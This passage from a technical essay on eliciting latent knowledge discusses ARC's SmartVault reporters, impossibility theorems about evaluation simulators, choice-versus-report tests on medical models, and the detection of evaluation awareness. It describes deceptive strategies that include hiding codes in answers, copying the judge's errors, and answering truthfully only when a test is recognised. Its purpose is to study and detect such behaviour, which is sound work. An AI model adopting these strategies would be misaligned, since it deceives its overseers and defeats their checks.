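In a simulated vault, an experimenter can expose the random reporter by changing something irrelevant off camera, such as the colour of the robber's shoes. The translator's answer stays the same, but the random reporter draws again and changes its answer about 18% of the time. Measuring sensitivity to relevant changes is therefore useful only alongside measuring sensitivity to irrelevant ones.

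ARC received 197 proposals and gave this family only honourable mentions. It awarded prizes for versions that needed a more elaborate counterexample:

- *Useful answers.* A second AI tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter gets a reward if it succeeds. Scrambled answers would be little help to an AI with limited computing power. But a reporter could hide a code in its wording or, if the rules prevent that, in details that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon.
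- *Interventions.* The developer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses one answer, reruns the later stages, and asks a person whether the other answers still make sense. A reporter could defeat this by watching one spot in the network. If the spot looks normal it simulates a person, and if someone has altered it, it reads the alteration as an instruction to simulate a person who believes something else.
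- *A series of reporters.* Developers start with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer, then enlarge it in small steps and keep each change to the reporter small. This captures a common hope that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest. It fails if the predictor acquires an entirely new way of representing the world, because the reporter then needs a whole new translation, and simulating a person may be easier.

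The last of these would make a good experiment. An experimenter could save the predictor and its reporter at many points in training, score each pair on disagreement questions, and check whether any fall in truthfulness coincides with a change in how the predictor represents the world.

*ELK Proposal* makes the predictor run part of its computation through a frozen model of a human. To get useful help, the predictor would have to tell this human what is going on. Evan Hubinger gave a counterexample in which the predictor could instead show the human the view from imaginary extra cameras. This would help with forecasting, but some tricks would fool those cameras too. *ELK Proposal* estimates a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

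ARC's report, its prize write-up and *ELK Proposal* show by argument that each of these penalties can fail. None of them describes a trial of any penalty on a trained network, and they contain no evidence about how often the penalties would fail.

Christiano and colleagues at ARC said that if they had to act in a hurry, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised is probably drawing on the predictor, so it deserves more weight than a majority that reports nothing wrong. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms, or just for differing from the others.

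### Comparing what a model reports with what it chooses

When a model acts as well as answers, its choices can also be compared with its reports. If a report contains everything the model knows about a question, the model's choices shouldn't reveal anything more. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* and ran it on medical diagnosis.

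They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If *θ* is the patient's true condition, *a* the model's choice and *p* its reported probability, a full report requires that

*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*,

which means that among patients with the same reported probability, the choice is unrelated to who is really ill. In an invented example, a model reports 30% for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill, so the reports look excellent. But the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in 60, of whom 10 are ill. Its choices distinguish a group with a 50% risk from one with a 17% risk, so something that guided its choices is missing from its reports.

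The test assumes very little about the model's objective. The objective may count false alarms as worse than missed cases, and the model may choose partly at random, as long as the objective depends only on the model's action and the patient's condition.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two tasks, on heart disease and diabetes, used real patient data. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used Bayes nets that a paediatric expert had built. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices contained information about the patient that the reports lacked. To see how much, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the report alone, then from the report and the choice together:

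| Model | Average fall in prediction error from adding the choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The gap was largest for heart disease, where adding the choice cut the error by 10% to 22%, depending on the model. For fever, the average reduction was only 2%.

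A gap of this kind can arise without concealment. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10%, or gives a slightly different figure each time, its reports will also lack information that affects its choices. Yamin and colleagues still found the gap after recalibrating the reported probabilities, but recalibration can't restore detail lost to rounding.

This test needs the true condition of every patient. Without it, a tester can see that a model treats patients with the same reported risk differently, but can't tell whether the difference reflects knowledge about the disease or some irrelevant preference. In medicine the truth often arrives later, and the tester can run the comparison then. Three other checks by Yamin and colleagues can do without it:

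- *Choices should follow reports.* As the reported risk rises, the model should move towards choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. The results clearly showed this in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly contradicted it in one, Llama on fever. The other six were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the reported risk rose.
- *Reports should survive rewording.* The researchers asked for the probability again and told the model how they would score its accuracy. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did when the same prompt was repeated. Llama's changed much more.
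- *Reports should add up.* If a model gives a 60% risk for smokers and 20% for others, and thinks a quarter of patients smoke, its overall figure should be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. The check itself needs no key, but that baseline does.

A human simulator could pass all three tests, because a sensible judge's beliefs also guide choices, stay the same when a question is reworded, and are consistent with one another. Passing all the tests on choices shows only that the model behaves like *some* roughly rational agent that believes its own reports. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough model could misreport on purpose and still pass.

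The comparison could still catch a human simulator that acts on knowledge its reporter leaves out. In the SmartVault, an experimenter could train the reporter on the judge's answers and train the same model to decide where to send a guard, scoring each decision by what happens to the diamond. On a disagreement question, the reporter might answer that the diamond is on its pedestal while the model sends the guard to the back door, where the robber is. The test depends on scoring decisions this way, because if the judge rated them too, the model might learn to send the guard wherever the judge would, and its decisions would then reflect the same mistake as its reports.

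## What a passed test allows one to conclude

In every test so far, somebody knew the answers. Even when a check needs no answer key, such as changing the camera, experimenters must first validate it on reporters whose type they know. A reporter could therefore pass by giving the answer that the best-informed person around, the experimenter, would believe. It would tell the truth wherever there is an answer key, but might not on other questions.

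### The reporter that simulates the experimenter

When all the training labels are correct, training could produce a reporter that gives the true answer, the answer the judge would believe, or the answer the experimenter believes. Disagreement questions expose only the reporter that gives the judge's answer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester initially assigns a 50% probability to the reporter being a direct translator, 40% to it predicting the judge, and 10% to it predicting the experimenter. Twenty truthful answers to independent disagreement questions nearly rule out the judge-predictor. The probability of the translator rises to 50/60, or 83%, and that of the experimenter-predictor to 17%. Another 20,000 truthful answers don't change these probabilities, because both reporters give the same answers.

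The best reply is that, in the Game of Life, a reporter can't predict what the experimenter will find without working out what is on the grid, because the experimenter gets the true answer by running the program and looking. If the block totals don't settle what is on the grid, the reporter has to get it from the predictor, as a direct translator does. A pass on such questions therefore shows that the reporter turns the predictor's knowledge into answers people can use. It doesn't show what the reporter does when nobody has a grid to look at. The reply is much weaker for exam questions, where a model can predict a well-informed person's answers from what it has read.

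A colleague can also test whether the reporter predicts what the experimenter would believe. Suppose the experimenter takes the answer key from the vault's event log, and the colleague secretly makes the log miss the thefts in 200 cases. Only the colleague knows where the key is now wrong. In those cases, a reporter that predicts the experimenter gives the log's answer, while a truthful one reports the thefts. But a reporter that predicts the colleague also reports the thefts, so it passes too. Each further check of this kind rules out reporters that predict the previous person, but not those that predict the person running the new check.

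### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues made this doubt precise with *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. Circles stand for facts about the world, as before. Squares stand for decisions, and an arrow into a square means the agent has that information when it decides. Diamonds stand for the score that training rewards.

In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the system can make a good guess about it, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine. They can reward an answer only for matching something they observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

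The diagram can also include an *evaluator*, whoever or whatever marks the answers. An answer scores 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess. ARC's human simulator is one example, but the evaluator could also be software, a panel with AI assistants, or the experimenter. The proofs don't depend on the choice of evaluator, so they also cover the reporter that simulates the experimenter.

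In this framework, an agent is a rule that specifies how the system would answer under every possible change to its environment. The agent is *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest possible expected score under every such change. If the wind gauge jams at zero and the score depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other measurements.

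Under Theorem 4.1, an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if its observations settle the answer and it is capable enough. Otherwise, an honest answer can be false because the agent lacks information or misuses it. A football referee lacks information if he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so he will sometimes make a wrong call in good faith. He misuses information if he wrongly believes that his perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes.

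The proof uses an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent close to optimal under every change must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. Let δ be the agent's *regret*, the expected score it loses compared with the best policy. For small δ, the probabilities in its model are off by at most about *k*δ, where *k* depends on the environment. If the observations determine the answer, the true answer has probability 1 in reality and at least 1 − *k*δ in the agent's model. When *k*δ is below ½, the agent's best guess must be the true answer. A tester can therefore use an answer key to measure the honesty of a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent.

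The theorem also assumes that the agent's answers don't affect what it reports on. A SmartVault reporter breaks this assumption if its answers determine which plan the vault carries out, though Friedl and colleagues point to a partial extension for such cases.

**When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes (Theorem 5.1).** A mistake is *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Answering with that verdict then earns the higher expected score, so a robustly capable agent does so instead of giving its own best guess about the truth.

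Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but makes some under other conditions. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator would give. In training, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that pursues the evaluator's approval expertly in all conditions performs as well there as an honest one. If the training procedure may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce this one.

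### How far the theorems reach

Friedl and colleagues call a training procedure *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Real procedures have inductive biases, but a bias towards honesty exempts a procedure from the theorem only if the developers have grounds for believing the bias exists. Experiments can supply such grounds, though not certainty.

The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it may not apply if a developer rewards or penalises what happens inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. Developers would still need evidence that such a method favours honest reporters, and a probe trained on the judge's easy questions has the ambiguity described earlier.

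The framework assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. Dropping this assumption wouldn't restore a guarantee of honesty, because a training strategy that guaranteed honesty in every world would have to guarantee it in worlds with shared concepts, which are the easier case. Without shared concepts, it is also unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something the agent's model doesn't contain.

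The impossibility theorem rules out certainty but does not estimate the risk. The statement that training "may produce an evaluation simulator" is true whether one run in a million produces one or nearly all do. An experimenter can measure the rate by training many copies that differ only in their random seed and classifying each one by its answers to disagreement questions. If none of 20 independent runs produces a simulator, the rate is below about 14% with 95% confidence. If none of 60 does, it is below about 5%. In the one-digit addition experiment, the outcome varied between runs, and three of nine left a model that still habitually agreed with users. These rates apply only to the procedure, model and kind of question tested.

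### Why students do not copy every error

According to Theorem 5.1, an ideal student copies every learnable mistake. The students in weak-to-strong experiments were often more accurate than their judges, which seems to contradict the theorem. The definition of "learnable" resolves much of this conflict, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 two-option questions. On 900 ordinary ones, the judge is wrong 10% of the time, with no visible pattern. The other 100 contain a negation, and the judge gets 80% of those wrong. A student that tries to match as many labels as possible can't tell which ordinary questions the judge will miss, so it does best by answering all 900 correctly. On the questions with a negation, it does best by always giving the wrong answer.

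| | Judge | Ideal evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 900 ordinary questions | 810 | 900 |
| Right on 100 questions with a negation | 20 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 90% |

The student beats its judge by seven points although it is a perfect evaluation simulator. If the same model reaches 95% when trained on true labels, its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 7/12, or about 0.58. It matches only 890 of the judge's labels, so it agrees with the truth slightly more often than with the judge. A simulator is certain to score a PGR of 0 only if it can predict every answer the judge gives. A high PGR is therefore weak evidence of honesty when some of the judge's errors are random. A tester has to look separately at the questions where the judge's errors are predictable, here the 100 with a negation.

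The example also shows that a judge's accuracy in its worst category can matter more than its overall accuracy. An ideal student would answer all 100 questions with a negation correctly if the judge were wrong on 40% of them, but would answer all 100 wrongly if the judge were wrong on 60%.

Real students also fall short of the ideal. They may not notice the cue, or training may stop before they learn a rare kind of mistake. Unlike randomness in the judge's errors, these obstacles could shrink as models improve or training gets longer. A student ignoring a predictable error today is therefore weaker evidence about future models than a student ignoring an error nobody could predict.

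### Answers the model has already read

Testing a model on newly generated facts instead of published ones shows how much of its pass came from remembering what it had read. To use invented figures, if the model is truthful on 90% of the disagreement questions about old games and 88% of those about new games, memory explains little of its success. If it is truthful on only 55% of those about new games, much of the pass probably came from memory.

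Even a test that uses new facts isn't conclusive, because the model may also have picked up a habit of explaining things honestly from its training text, which was Christiano's worry about the French test. Developers will train real systems on much the same text, so those systems should start with the same habit, and a test on a language model is representative in that respect. But the test can't show whether the habit extends to subjects on which nobody has ever written sincerely.

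### Planted errors and learned ones

Quirky models and other test models make errors that an experimenter introduced, and these may have little in common with the errors a model learns on its own. Research on detecting deception has the same difficulty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet properly validate a deception detector, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

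Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish reflexes from strategies. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who couldn't be fooled. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is named Alice is probably more like the dog. A tester can tell the two apart by changing what the other party believes and checking whether the behaviour changes. Similarly, a tester can identify a judge-predictor by bringing in a more perceptive judge.

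Planting an error can also change what the model takes to be true. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right, in which case it has no hidden knowledge to elicit. Researchers sometimes try to implant a belief deliberately by fine-tuning a model on invented documents that treat the belief as fact. Smith and colleagues cite work showing that this sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible.

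A prompt alone may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. On the role-playing prompts of the honesty benchmark MASK, by contrast, asking Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. A tester who uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, and assumes the belief is unchanged in the test, may therefore count an honest answer as dishonest.

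An ELK test can avoid part of this problem because it doesn't have to establish intention. It compares the model's answer with the truth and with the judge's answer. A reporter that follows the judge by reflex is as useless to the vault's owner as one that plans to deceive. If the judges are real people, the experimenter also doesn't need to plant errors, and can instead record the mistakes they make naturally.

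The tester still has to show that the model believed something other than what it reported. Smith and colleagues say that an observer can usually infer any one of beliefs, desires and actions from the other two. A chatbot's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and its actions mostly consist of producing more text. A predictor gives better evidence because it has been trained towards accurate forecasts. Smith and colleagues would caution that "reduce the training loss" may be too abstract to count as something a model wants. They see more promise in agents whose actions can contradict their words.

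They argue that nobody can currently demonstrate that detectors developed on simple cases work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that these detectors will fail there. A developer would want that demonstration before halting a deployment because of the detector's output. The same applies to a probe that has succeeded only on planted errors.

### Models that recognise a test

Models are increasingly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get a task done or to assess the AI. A transcript's score was the share of replies that pointed to an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6.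 In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted. The scores also depend partly on style. Among transcripts of real use, differences in which model wrote them explained 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. The method also assumes that models answer the questions honestly, which Li and colleagues acknowledge nobody has tested.

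Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the more open question of what job the person behind a prompt most likely had. It very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely did so for prompts from real users.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points to experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about being evaluated reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports evidence on both sides. In one study, steering models' awareness of tests changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. In another, adding or removing explicit statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers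 of open-weight reasoning models.

In ELK, a reporter that predicts the answers of whoever marks its work can switch from simulating the human judge to simulating the experimenter when it recognises a test. Because the experimenter has an answer key, the reporter would then give true answers. It would report a theft in the laboratory, but later report that the diamond in the vault was safe even if it had been stolen.

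A tester can check whether a model's answers depend on who is marking them by asking the same questions under two descriptions. The questions should be ones where the truth differs from what a human judge would believe. In one description, researchers hold the correct answers; in the other, nobody will ever be able to check. A direct translator, which reports what the model believes, should answer the same way under both. If truthful answers fall from 90% to 60% (invented figures) when nobody can check, the answers depend on who is marking. If they stay at 90%, the result is evidence of direct translation only to the extent that the model believed the description, since it may have taken "nobody can check" for part of a test.

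In a small artificial world, the tester can better guard against the model recognising the test. The training questions and the disagreement questions can come from the same generator in the same format, with nothing to show which ones have a hidden key. The tester can then ask the model to tell the two sets apart, as Li and colleagues did with transcripts. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model found no usable sign of a test, at least when asked. Matching the two sets is much harder with a chatbot, because its ordinary conversations look nothing like an experiment.

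### Climbing the ladder of judges

Christiano's four kinds of question are ordered from those that people answer quickly to those they never get right. The first three kinds have answer keys, so among them an experimenter can use results on the easier kinds to predict results on the next, record the prediction, and check it.

Three rungs make for a short series, but an experimenter can divide them further by giving people different amounts of time. At each step, the model trains on questions that people answer correctly in the shorter time. It then faces disagreement questions, which people get wrong in the shorter time and right in the longer one. The score counts only questions that a copy trained on true answers gets right, so that ignorance can't explain a failure. In this invented example, each prediction comes from a straight line through the earlier scores:

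| Training labels from people given | Test questions that take people | Predicted truthful answers | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 minute | – | 92% |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | – | 90% |
| 10 minutes | 1 hour | 88% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 85% | 61% |

With 300 questions per step, chance alone can move each measured score by up to about four points in either direction. The third result fits its prediction, and the fourth clearly doesn't.

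The experimenter would next examine the 117 wrong answers in the last step. If each question has three wrong options, about 39 random errors would match those of the people given an hour. If 90 match, while a control model that never trained on those people's labels makes only 20 of the same errors, the model has probably begun to predict its judges' answers. If the matches are close to 39, honesty has failed to generalise for a more ordinary reason, such as unfamiliar wording. A score far above the prediction could mean that the answers were in the pretraining text or that the model recognised the test.

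A second version of the experiment trains the model on ten-second labels only and tests it on every step above. If the model stays truthful even on the questions that take a day, it can't just be predicting its labellers. A sceptic would have to suppose that it is imitating people far more careful than any who labelled its data. That is quite believable for a language model, which has read the work of careful people, but less so for a model that has learned only from a game.

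### The last step

Nobody can score the fourth rung, so any conclusion about it depends on whether it resembles the rungs below. People who expect honesty to continue there can argue that the limit of human ability affects only what humans can check. The diamond is in the bag or on the pedestal whether or not anyone can work it out, and a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge has the same task in both cases.

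Christiano proposed a way to test this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Researchers would first find out what determines whether honesty carries over, then check whether questions that humans can't answer are unusual in those respects. For instance, if honesty broke down on long questions and unfamiliar topics, but the judge's ability made no difference once length and familiarity were held equal, then moving to questions that humans can't answer would look like an ordinary step. He thought that success on held-out kinds of knowledge should eventually make pessimists less worried, and that failure should trouble optimists because the experiments use subjects that the model already understands. He was sceptical of anyone who concedes that honesty doesn't carry over today but expects that it will later merely because models will be smarter.

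ARC's worst-case view starts from a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts. Christiano and colleagues used this reporter to argue against training on better labels, and the same objection applies here. The reporter would score well on every rung that has an answer key, then fail on the first trick that depends on physics no human knows. The method stops working for this reporter exactly at the limit of human understanding, so consistently good scores on the lower rungs don't help predict the failure.

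There may also be no experiment that would reveal the failure, a worry raised in Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. The sensors that record an experiment's result may be compromised beyond repair. Or the tampering may affect the equipment that carries out the experiment, so that the human sees something entirely different from the experiment the AI proposed. One hope is to use the same sensors and equipment that the AI needs for its own work, because tampering that ruined them should hamper the AI too.

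The two sides disagree partly about what networks learn and partly about how much assurance a developer needs, and the ladder provides evidence only about what networks learn. A tester who sees five predictions in a row come true, on a model trained without human text, has good reason to expect honesty on the next step of the same kind. That may be enough for a developer who uses the reporter as one alarm among several, but not for one who would let it approve plans by itself. A single undetected failure could then lose the diamond, and the reporter ARC imagines would have produced the same five results.

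The table gives the strongest conclusion each result permits, provided the answer key is sound, the judge's errors are learnable and there are enough questions.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model answers correctly wherever the judge does | It is competent on those questions; the result doesn't favour either reporter |
| The student is more accurate than its judge | It did not learn all of the judge's errors; it may still predict the judge as well as anyone could |
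| The model repeats the judge's errors far more often than a control does | Training on the judge's labels taught it those errors |
| The model answers disagreement questions truthfully, but the facts are in published text | It isn't simply predicting this judge; it may be predicting a better-informed person |
| The model answers truthfully about newly generated facts that the judge's evidence doesn't settle | It reports what the predictor knows about facts of this kind, at least where a key exists |
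| A probe trained on easy questions gives the true answer where the judge is wrong | The truth is readable from the activations on those questions; the reporter may not use it |
| The point at which the answers change doesn't move with the camera | Visibility doesn't determine the answers for this series of tricks |
| Answers don't change when the model is told that nobody can check | There is no sign that its honesty depends on an answer key, if it believed the statement |
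| None of 60 training runs produces a simulator | With 95% confidence, this procedure produces one in fewer than about 5% of runs, as far as these questions can detect it |
| Every prediction on the ladder comes true | Honesty carries over steps of the kind tested; the step to questions nobody can answer is still an extrapolation |
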